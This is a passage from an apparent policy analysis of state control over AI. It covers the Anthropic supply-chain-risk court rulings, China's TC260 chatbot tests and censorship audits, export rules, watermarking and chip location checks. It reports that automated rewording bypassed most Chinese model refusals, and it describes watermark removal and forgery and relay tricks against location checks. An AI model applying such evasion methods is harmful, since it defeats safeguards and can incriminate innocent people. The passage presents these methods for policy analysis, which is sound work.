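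The majority rejected the free speech claim because they saw no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation. The department had awarded Anthropic a large contract despite years of advocacy, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". On due process, the majority held that the need for speed justified giving notice afterwards. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

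Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and therefore requires deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not allow. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Because she thought the law did not authorise the designation, she did not decide the free speech question.

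| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | § 3252 designation, federal ban and ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | § 4713 designation |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes: the law targets covert, hostile acts | No: control over the product's function is enough |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
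| Notice | Anthropic should have had it first | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and bans cancelled | Designation stands |

### Why the courts disagreed

The two definitions explain much of the difference between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But both courts applied the same First Amendment and still disagreed about the government's motive. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the boycott, which are much harder to explain as the end of a contract dispute.

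The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same statement, on 26 February. A better test would be how the department treated a supplier that refused the same term quietly. If it only stopped buying from that supplier, this would suggest that the department punished Anthropic for speaking out. Hegseth said that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns, so there is no such case to compare.

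In his ultimatum, Hegseth presented signing the contract as the way for Anthropic to avoid designation, but signing would have left the company just as able to tamper with its next model. If the risk was sabotage, he was using the designation as leverage to win a contract term, which is the strongest sign of political control. If the risk was the company's restrictions, as the D.C. Circuit held, his demand addressed it directly. Neither account justifies the ban on private deals with military contractors.

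### The appeals and NSPM-11

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

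The government had 60 days to appeal Lin's judgment, but an appeal would not automatically suspend it. Until a higher court intervenes, Anthropic remains designated a supply chain risk under only one of the two laws.

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which addresses suppliers that limit government use of their models. Such a memorandum can direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot change either law's definition of a supply chain risk, so the main legal question remains with the courts and Congress.

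### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but the public cannot vote out a company's executives. A supplier that forbids autonomous weapons could later forbid using its model to help an ally, or change its terms after a takeover. A military with five AI suppliers might have to check an urgent operation against five sets of private rules. Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

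This is a good reason for a government to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier, especially one that, like Anthropic, offers to help with the move. The department replied that ending its own contracts would not remove Claude from its contractors' work. Lin thought that ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, and she saw no explanation of why the department had found those rules inadequate.

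Anthropic's best argument is that "all lawful uses" lets the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. Laws written when officials had to read files one at a time may permit searches that amount to mass surveillance once a model can read them all. An official who is told to spy on the government's critics can refuse or warn a journalist. If AI systems replace such officials, a risk the Forethought report describes, a supplier's limits could restore part of that check. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, although their employers compete with it.

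So far, a company's limits on government use have been a weak check. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, so it would probably learn of a breach only if someone leaked it or a contractor mentioned it. The department can also turn to less demanding suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it at about the time Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. One company's refusal can delay an abuse and alert the public, but cannot prevent it. If all the leading developers refused, they could prevent much more, but a handful of executives would then have the veto over defence policy that Hegseth objected to. A law against the two uses would bind every supplier, and voters could change it.

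### What the rulings leave unsettled

Under both rulings, a company can still turn down a contract term, and the government can still stop buying from it. Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would be lawful, or whether Anthropic was right to refuse them.

It is unclear how much further the government can go. Any agency head can use § 4713, and most developers train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, an agency might be able to designate almost any developer if it found that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The D.C. Circuit accepted a "clean break", which suggests that the second condition would not be hard to meet. CCIA fears that the law, meant to guard against foreign espionage, could be used to coerce suppliers.

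No court has tested Hegseth's other threat either, which was to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, so removing them could require the company to train a different model. An order to do that would go well beyond making a company sell the government a product it already has.

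## China's approval system for AI services

China's rules for approving public chatbots openly list political content as something to be restricted, alongside terrorism, pornography and breaches of privacy. A company has to show that its model rarely produces such content and nearly always refuses direct requests for it. The American disputes, by contrast, are about whether officials had political motives that they did not admit.

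### From the 2023 measures to a filing

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, the official purposes are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only for its own research does not need approval. AGORA, a database of AI laws, also has an English text.

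Article 17 requires any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details with the authorities. The requirement depends on a service's influence rather than on how dangerous its abilities are, and it could apply to almost any popular general-purpose chatbot.

Filing requires a company to submit evidence that its model passes a set of tests. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, set out these tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches supporting material. If it does its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report. A company that builds on another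 firm's foundation model may use only one that has already been filed, which keeps unfiled foreign models out of public chatbots.

A company that misses some requirements can still submit a report, with an explanation or a plan to fix the problem. The document does not specify how many failures the authorities will tolerate, so they have considerable discretion.

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

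### The 31 risks

Both documents use the same list of risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" (8) | Inciting subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the country's image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits |
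| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, or of another kind |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; unfair or monopolistic competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Harm to health; misuse of someone's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
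| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not badly wrong but does not help the user |

Much of this list could appear in an American company's usage policy, but the political items protect the state rather than a person. The list makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of an official's corruption could count as harming the country's image.

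### How a political rule becomes a score

Separatism is an example of how the authorities turn such a rule into something a company can test. The company first compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 on separatism, and then writes test questions. A request for a leaflet urging a region to declare independence would probably go into the bank of questions the model should refuse. A question about how China governs its autonomous regions would go into the bank of questions it should answer, which must cover China's political system, ethnic groups and history.

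| What the company tests | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | – | 4,000 items by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand; 98% by software |
| General answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

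At least 50 of the 2,000 general questions and at least 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse must concern separatism. If a question bank only meets these minimums, a random sample of 300 questions the model should refuse would include about 12 on separatism. The model may fail to refuse up to 15 of the 300, so it could answer all 12 and still pass with a score of 96% if it refused the rest.

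The authorities do not have to accept that result, because TC260-003 is also a reference for officials judging a service, and nothing in it prevents them from asking their own questions. The published documents do not contain the keywords or the test questions. Companies must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly. A subject that becomes sensitive this week could be on the keyword list next week without any change to the public rule.

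The limit on refusals protects users, since a company can't pass by blocking every mention of Chinese politics. But it also gives the company a reason to have the model answer along approved lines. TC260-003 reinforces this by requiring companies to check users' inputs during every conversation and guide the model towards "positive" content.

### What the audits found

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries with questions about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. The language of the question had a less predictable effect. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. In some apparent refusals,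 the model only said that it did not recognise the person, so the refusal rate is an imperfect measure of censorship.

Pan and Xu compared nine Chinese and non-Chinese models on 145 political questions. They measured refusals, answer length and how often answers were completely inaccurate, and attributed the gap between the two groups to China's regulations, according to a summary in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). The regulations are a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. A model trained on Chinese websites learns from text that censors have already edited, so it could avoid some subjects even if no regulator had tested it.

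Models can also suppress information without refusing to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the answer. Someone who read only the answer would not have known that the model had left anything out.

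*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models often deflected political requests made in Chinese by sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Earlier research had found that Chinese internet censorship tolerated a good deal of criticism and focused on posts that could lead to collective action. The models were also sensitive to collective action, but they refused requests involving political criticism too.

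The 2026 audit of vision-language models, which can describe pictures, similarly found a shift from refusing to describe sensitive pictures to describing them in terms that match the state's account. The results fitted a statistical model in which the prompt's language and the model's country of origin have independent effects, so asking in English would not remove the effect of origin.

One would expect models to deflect and reframe questions when their developers have to limit both forbidden content and refusals. However, none of these audits shows that the standard caused this behavior. Researchers could test that by putting the same questions to versions of a model from before and after its developer prepared it for filing.

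### What stays in a downloaded model

A Chinese chatbot's political limits come partly from its weights and partly from the service around it. Rules on training data affect the weights. For example, TC260-003 prohibits training on information that the authorities have blocked under China's cybersecurity laws. Keyword filters, monitoring staff and account suspensions are part of the service and do not come with downloaded weights.

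The 2024 document called for companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard instead requires each company to set and announce its own limit. A user who keeps rephrasing a forbidden question could therefore lose access to the hosted chatbot, while someone with a downloaded copy of the model could keep trying.

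*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reports that when Chinese models refused a request in English, an automated search for other wordings got an answer in the vast majority of cases. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

Researchers have traced some of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 to the weights, so it persists when people run the model on their own computers. Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan occasionally returned a canned refusal, which could instead come from a filter outside the model. An auditor can distinguish censorship in the weights from external filtering by sending the same prompts to the hosted service and to a downloaded copy of the same version. Any consistent difference must come from the service or its settings.

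The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a phone or another device. The device must check outputs against a keyword library, update the library when it goes online and keep safety logs that it can upload or export. This extends the controls of a hosted service to a model on the user's own hardware. A company in Brazil that downloaded the raw weights would avoid these controls, but its model would still show the effects of any political training.

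### Switching off during the examination

In June 2025, several competing companies disabled some chatbot features while more than 13 million students sat the national university entrance exam. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao would not answer questions about photographed test papers, and that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Users who asked why were told this was to keep the exam fair.

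The aim was sensible, the interruption was brief, and users could see the restriction and learn the reason for it. But people who needed photo recognition for other purposes also lost it, and the reports did not identify a published order that a user could have challenged. The episode shows that the main providers can disable the same feature for most of the country during the same hours. They could do this just as easily during a protest, when people might want help reading photographs of official notices.

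### Limits on models leaving China

The filing rules cover services inside China, but in 2026 the government also began to consider which models companies could make available abroad. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, and new penalties for leaking or stealing AI technology. Two of the report's sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

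At a separate meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control for open-source AI. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers could release the most sensitive models only within China or not at all.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubted that fear of dissidents would lead the government to stop open releases. The authorities already check identities and monitor the platforms a dissident would need to reach people, and the best models need expensive hardware. He thought it entirely possible that a hacking threat to China would change the government's mind.

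The proposal that followed in October, *Announcement No. 48* (2026) from the commerce and science ministries, did cover hacking. It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. It would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and the ministry can require registration in other cases by sending a notice.

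A commerce ministry spokesperson said the measure was meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, was not directed at any country, and would leave most AI technology free to export. Publishing a model openly would qualify for an automatic licence, granted more or less on application, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The government has so far added a procedural requirement for open releases but has not stopped them.

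The Chinese proposal is almost the reverse of the US order of June, which restricted foreigners' use of two models. China's commerce ministry would control the transfer of restricted technology abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an API or an app. This fits the ordinary meaning of "export" better, and a foreign accountant could still use a Chinese model to work on a spreadsheet.

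It still leaves room for favouritism. The ministry promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A country's access to restricted technology could then depend partly on membership, which has little to do with the danger of malicious code.

### India's two-week rule

On 1 March 2024, a few weeks before a general election, India's information technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory also told them not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections. About a week earlier, a minister had accused Google's Gemini of breaking Indian law with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

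The advisory did not define an unreliable model, so officials could have applied it to any chatbot, since all of them make mistakes. After start-up founders and investors objected, the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but still asked platforms to label unreliable models.

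India's rule was far vaguer than China's, but it lasted only two weeks because people could criticize it publicly and the government was willing to back down. China's standard, TC260-003, is precise enough for outsiders to calculate what a model must score, which they cannot do for the secret American review framework. It provides no independent review for a company whose filing fails, though the company could try China's general procedures for challenging official decisions. Users whose questions a chatbot deflects can read the rule that probably explains why and complain to the provider, but the provider has to satisfy the same authorities, and the standard gives users no independent body to appeal to.

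## Whether a watermark identifies content or people

Access controls stop working once a user has the model's answer, but a watermark in the answer can still reveal that an AI system wrote it, or which account requested it, depending on how much information the designer puts in the watermark.

### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the "green list" method, on which many later schemes build. A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. Before each choice, the software feeds a secret key and the previous token into a random-number generator, which splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often. Where only one word makes sense, such as "Obama"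 after "Barack", the increase is too small to change the choice.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without using the model. The detector then calculates how far the count is from what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies.

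Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the two lists are equally long, so γ = 0.5. Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the detector counts 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

About 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4 and detected 98.4% of marked passages of this length. In most of the passages they missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting memorised text.

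The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for this example gives about 1 in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found that detectors using z flag more unmarked text than the theory predicts. Even at a rate of 1 in 90,000, an agency that scanned ten million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 110 of them.

### SynthID and signed metadata

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version, which adds the mark as the model picks each word. It replaces the random numbers that normally settle the choice with numbers computed from a key and the preceding words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead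 of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise them afterwards. Because the mark is added during word selection and not stored in the weights, people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave it out.

In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported that more than 100 billion images and videos had been marked. By October the company counted more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That month Google opened a detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it recognises marks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The detector will find no mark in a file from any other company's model.

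Anthropic uses a version of SynthID for text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude models back to Opus 3 as marked, although the watermark can fail on some older ones if a developer changes certain settings.

The usual format for provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes or edits a picture cryptographically signs the picture's provenance record, which makes any later change to either one detectable. Google's Pixel 10 phone adds such a record to its photographs, and Claude adds one to the image files it produces. A screenshot doesn't include the record, but it usually preserves a watermark in the pixels.

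### From one bit to 32

A detector that answers only yes or no gives one bit of information, which indicates whether a machine probably helped write the text. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 accounts, 24 bits 16.8 million, and 32 bits 4.3 billion, which is more than enough to give every user of the largest chatbot a different number.

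Researchers have been working towards marks of this size. *SAEMark* (2025) describes a 2024 scheme that embeds a user's ID in generated text. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues gave user IDs and timestamps as examples of what commercial watermarks increasingly need to carry, and tested messages of up to 64 bits. In *Look It Up* (2026), Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk recovered 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens, about the length of a letter to a newspaper.

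*XMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents such marks as a way to trace malicious use. A mark could lead investigators to someone who generated bomb threats or fake intimate pictures, even if the file had been shared many times. But if an official asked a chatbot to summarise a memo and the summary leaked, it would carry the same kind of mark, and the software that reads the mark cannot distinguish a leak from a threat.

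Naming an account also takes much stronger evidence than showing that a machine wrote something. Suppose a provider gave each of 4.3 billion accounts its own key and tested a text against all of them, accepting any match that would occur by chance once in 90,000 tries. A text written entirely by a person would match about 48,000 accounts. According to *MirrorMark* (2026), a central difficulty of the field is picking one message out of a great many while keeping false alarms rare.

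Colour printers offer a precedent. Many colour laser printers cover each page with tiny yellow dots that are almost invisible. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one Xerox series and found that they encoded the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The dots were meant to help catch counterfeiters, but the printers added them to every colour page, and few owners knew.

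In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret NSA report, and outsiders read a printer's serial number and a date from its printer tracking dots. The FBI had already arrested the source, Reality Winner. According to the FBI's affidavit, NSA records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had been in email contact with the site from a work computer. Without such records, the dots would have identified only a printer. Similarly, an identifier in an AI watermark would lead to a person only if somebody held a list matching identifiers to accounts.

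### What the law requires in China, the EU and California

China's labeling rules, available in English from AGORA as *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on much AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. According to Asia Growth Partners, the hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a number for the piece of content, and the rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that a provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if it spells out the user's responsibilities and keeps the relevant logs for at least six months.

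Chinese platforms must check posts for the hidden label and tell the public what they find. According to Inside Privacy, a platform labels a post "suspected" AI content if it finds no hidden label and no declaration by the user but has other evidence that AI generated the content. A platform under political pressure could put the "suspected" label on a genuine video of a protest.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI output detectable by machine, with extra time for older systems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) supplies the details that the article leaves open, for companies that choose to sign it. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories add digitally signed metadata where the file format allows it, and they watermark everything except very short text.

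California's AI Transparency Act also began to apply on 2 August, and an amendment that became law on 30 September extended it to providers of any size. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the amended text.

| | China | EU (code of practice) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video, text over 200 tokens | Images, audio, video |
| What the hidden mark must record | Type of content, provider's name or code, content number | That AI made or altered the content; provider, system and time are optional | Provider, system and version, date and time, a unique identifier, whether AI made or altered the content |
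| User's identity | No requirement to include it | Kept out of the metadata unless strictly necessary or the user asks | No requirement to include it; the public tool shows personal information only with the user's express consent |
| Logs | At least six months for users who get content without a visible label | Optional, and limited to outputs | No requirement in the disclosure rules |
| Who can read the mark | Platforms, which must check it, and regulators | The public, though companies may limit text detectors to vetted experts | The public, through a free tool |

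None of these laws requires a mark to name the user. But China's content number and California's unique identifier could each identify the user if the provider stored it with their account. California restricts what the public tool may reveal and what providers may collect through it, but its disclosure rules do not stop a provider from keeping a table of identifiers and accounts, which the police could demand. The risk is greater in China, where the authorities already check the identities of people who use online platforms.

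The EU code comes closest to requiring marks that identify only content, since it doesn't require an identifying number. It also states that it creates no general duty to store users' prompts. However, its warning against including private information applies to metadata, and the measure on watermarks has no such warning. A company that hid an account number in a watermark would instead be subject to general data protection law.

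### Removal and forgery

Light editing seldom removes a good watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing one from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of the tokens. Google's researchers reported detecting 99.72% of images marked with a version of SynthID after the worst of the alterations they tried, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked images. Rijo notes that this figure comes from the company's own tests. A determined person can remove a text mark by rewriting the text completely, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warns of online tools that claim to strip SynthID from images.

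A user-level mark would therefore work best for catching people who do not know about it or do not try to remove it. A professional fraudster could avoid the mark by using an unmarked open-weight model, but an official leaking a document for the first time might not think to do so.

A damaged mark can also point to the wrong person. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90% accuracy in recovering 32 bits from 300 tokens after paraphrasing. If that is the share of individual bits recovered, as such figures usually are, and errors are random, all 32 bits would be right in only about 3% of texts. If a service had a billion accounts spread evenly over the 4.3 billion possible numbers, almost one in four wrong numbers would match someone else's account. Janas and colleagues reduce this problem by turning each number into a longer code, so that a reading with a few errors is still closest to the correct code.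 A detector should also return no name when no code is close.

Forgery is more dangerous because the forger can choose whom to incriminate. In 2024 Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that for under $50 an attacker could learn enough about several text watermarks that experts had considered safe to forge or remove them, with an average success rate above 80%. This is a good reason not to treat a watermark alone as proof, although the same attack may not work on the marks that Google and Anthropic use now. Signed metadata is harder to forge because the forger needs the signer's private key.

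A forged watermark can discredit a genuine document by marking it as AI-generated. If the watermark also contains an account number, a forgery can make an innocent person look like the author of a threat. Someone who steals that person's password can do the same without forging anything, because every text they generate will carry the victim's account number.

A genuine watermark can also mislead. Claude's watermark shows that the model was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office could put an AI signature on its own work by having Claude tidy or translate it. If a dissident used Claude to translate her account of an arrest, the police would have an excuse to call it machine-made, even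 if the mark held only one bit and did not identify her.

### Designs that limit abuse

The simplest way to protect users is to leave identifying information out of the watermark, because a company can't be forced to extract information the watermark doesn't contain. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor the key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the chat. Leaving out the identifier makes some crimes harder to trace, though a provider that keeps logs may still find the account by searching them for the text. The same search would find a journalist, so omitting the identifier protects people only to the extent that the provider limits its logs.

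Outsiders cannot easily check such a promise. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to tell from Claude's answers alone whether they carried a watermark. Ten versions of a published test found nothing useful on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern on Fable and none on two models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered in certain test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed a pattern of the same size, so a real watermark is the more likely explanation.

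Confirming what a mark contains is even harder than confirming that it exists. A mark that held an account number would have to vary by account, so an auditor could send identical prompts from many accounts and look for word preferences that differed consistently between them. This test might reveal account numbers if the provider embedded them for everyone, but it would probably miss them if the provider did so only for a few people under investigation. To rule that out, the auditor would need to inspect the software that applies the mark and confirm that the provider was using that software.

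Public detectors let people who face a false accusation run the test themselves, but forgers can use the same tool to check their work. As a compromise, Google requires a login, limits the number of checks a day and bans automated queries. It deletes uploaded files once the result is ready but keeps a digital signature of each one for 24 hours.

Claude's text detector is open only to approved organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, the media and researchers. The EU code allows this restriction for text because the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. Yet an unreliable result can do more harm when the police use it than when a curious reader does, and an accused writer cannot run the test herself. The code treats the restriction as temporary and requires companies to provide a signed copy of any result on request, which would at least let a lawyer confirm what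 the detector reported.

If a legislature requires some content to be traceable, it could split the power to trace it between the provider and an independent body. The watermark would contain a random number, the provider would keep the key that reads it, and the independent body would keep the list that matches numbers to accounts. Neither could identify a user without the other, and the body would open the list only on a judge's order. Deleting old entries would limit how far back anyone could look. This would stop a curious employee or a single official, but not a government that controlled the judges or a provider that secretly kept its own copy of the list.

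A photographer may want credit for a picture, and a newspaper may want readers to know that a picture is its own. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, expects companies to use C2PA and a related specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group for the optional parts of the EU code. The code encourages companies to keep any personal details in a separate field from the AI label, so that software could remove those details and leave the label. California's tool may show a name only after the user has read a warning that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

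These fields remain optional only while people can reach an audience without them. If a large platform hid photographs without a named author, a witness to police violence would have to choose between staying anonymous and having the picture seen.

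## Whether a chip can enforce a rule without giving one party an off switch

API gates and watermarks do not restrict people who run open-weight models on their own machines, but those people still need chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in an AI chip or its firmware (the basic software that runs the chip) that reports on or restricts how the owner uses the chip. It could reach users whom no other control reaches, so its misuse would also be harder to escape.

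The weakest of these mechanisms reports roughly where a chip is. Stronger ones check what the chip is running, stop the chip when a licence expires or shut it down remotely. Ansari rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term (engineers could build it without fundamental research), requiring research and development (plausible, but with no working prototype) or speculative.

### Where the chip is

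In a location check, a trusted server called a landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip, then sends the signed number back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If v is the signal's speed and t is the time for the round trip, the distance d to the chip satisfies

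d ≤ v × t / 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark.

This distance is an upper bound because other delays add to the signal's travel time. Cables seldom run straight, routers hold data briefly, and the chip needs a moment to sign. A chip 300 km away might easily take 10 milliseconds to reply. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use that speed and set the limit at 1,500 km.

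A buyer might claim that some chips are in Singapore when they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A relay in Singapore could forward each number from the landmark to Shenzhen and return the signed answer, but the round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A landmark in Singapore that required a reply within 10 milliseconds would detect the delay. The relay could answer in time only if it had the chip's secret key, so the check depends on that key staying secret.

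The landmark records which chip replied and how quickly, but not what the chip was computing. A chip forecasting the weather would send the same kind of reply as one training a hacking model.

The method is also imprecise. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so achieving that accuracy would require a landmark in or near the same city. Even then, the method could not distinguish an approved data centre from an unapproved one across the street. A damaged cable can also slow a reply, so a late reply is a reason to inspect the site but does not prove smuggling.

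Setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

Nvidia already has a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia says covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Delay measurements alone do not reveal what a GPU is being used for. But the product is mainly a maintenance tool, so it also records how hard each GPU is working, how much power it draws and how it uses its memory and network links, and these records may reveal a good deal about the work. Ansari cites research in which software used similar signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody in that research was trying to hide the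 training.

### What the chip is running

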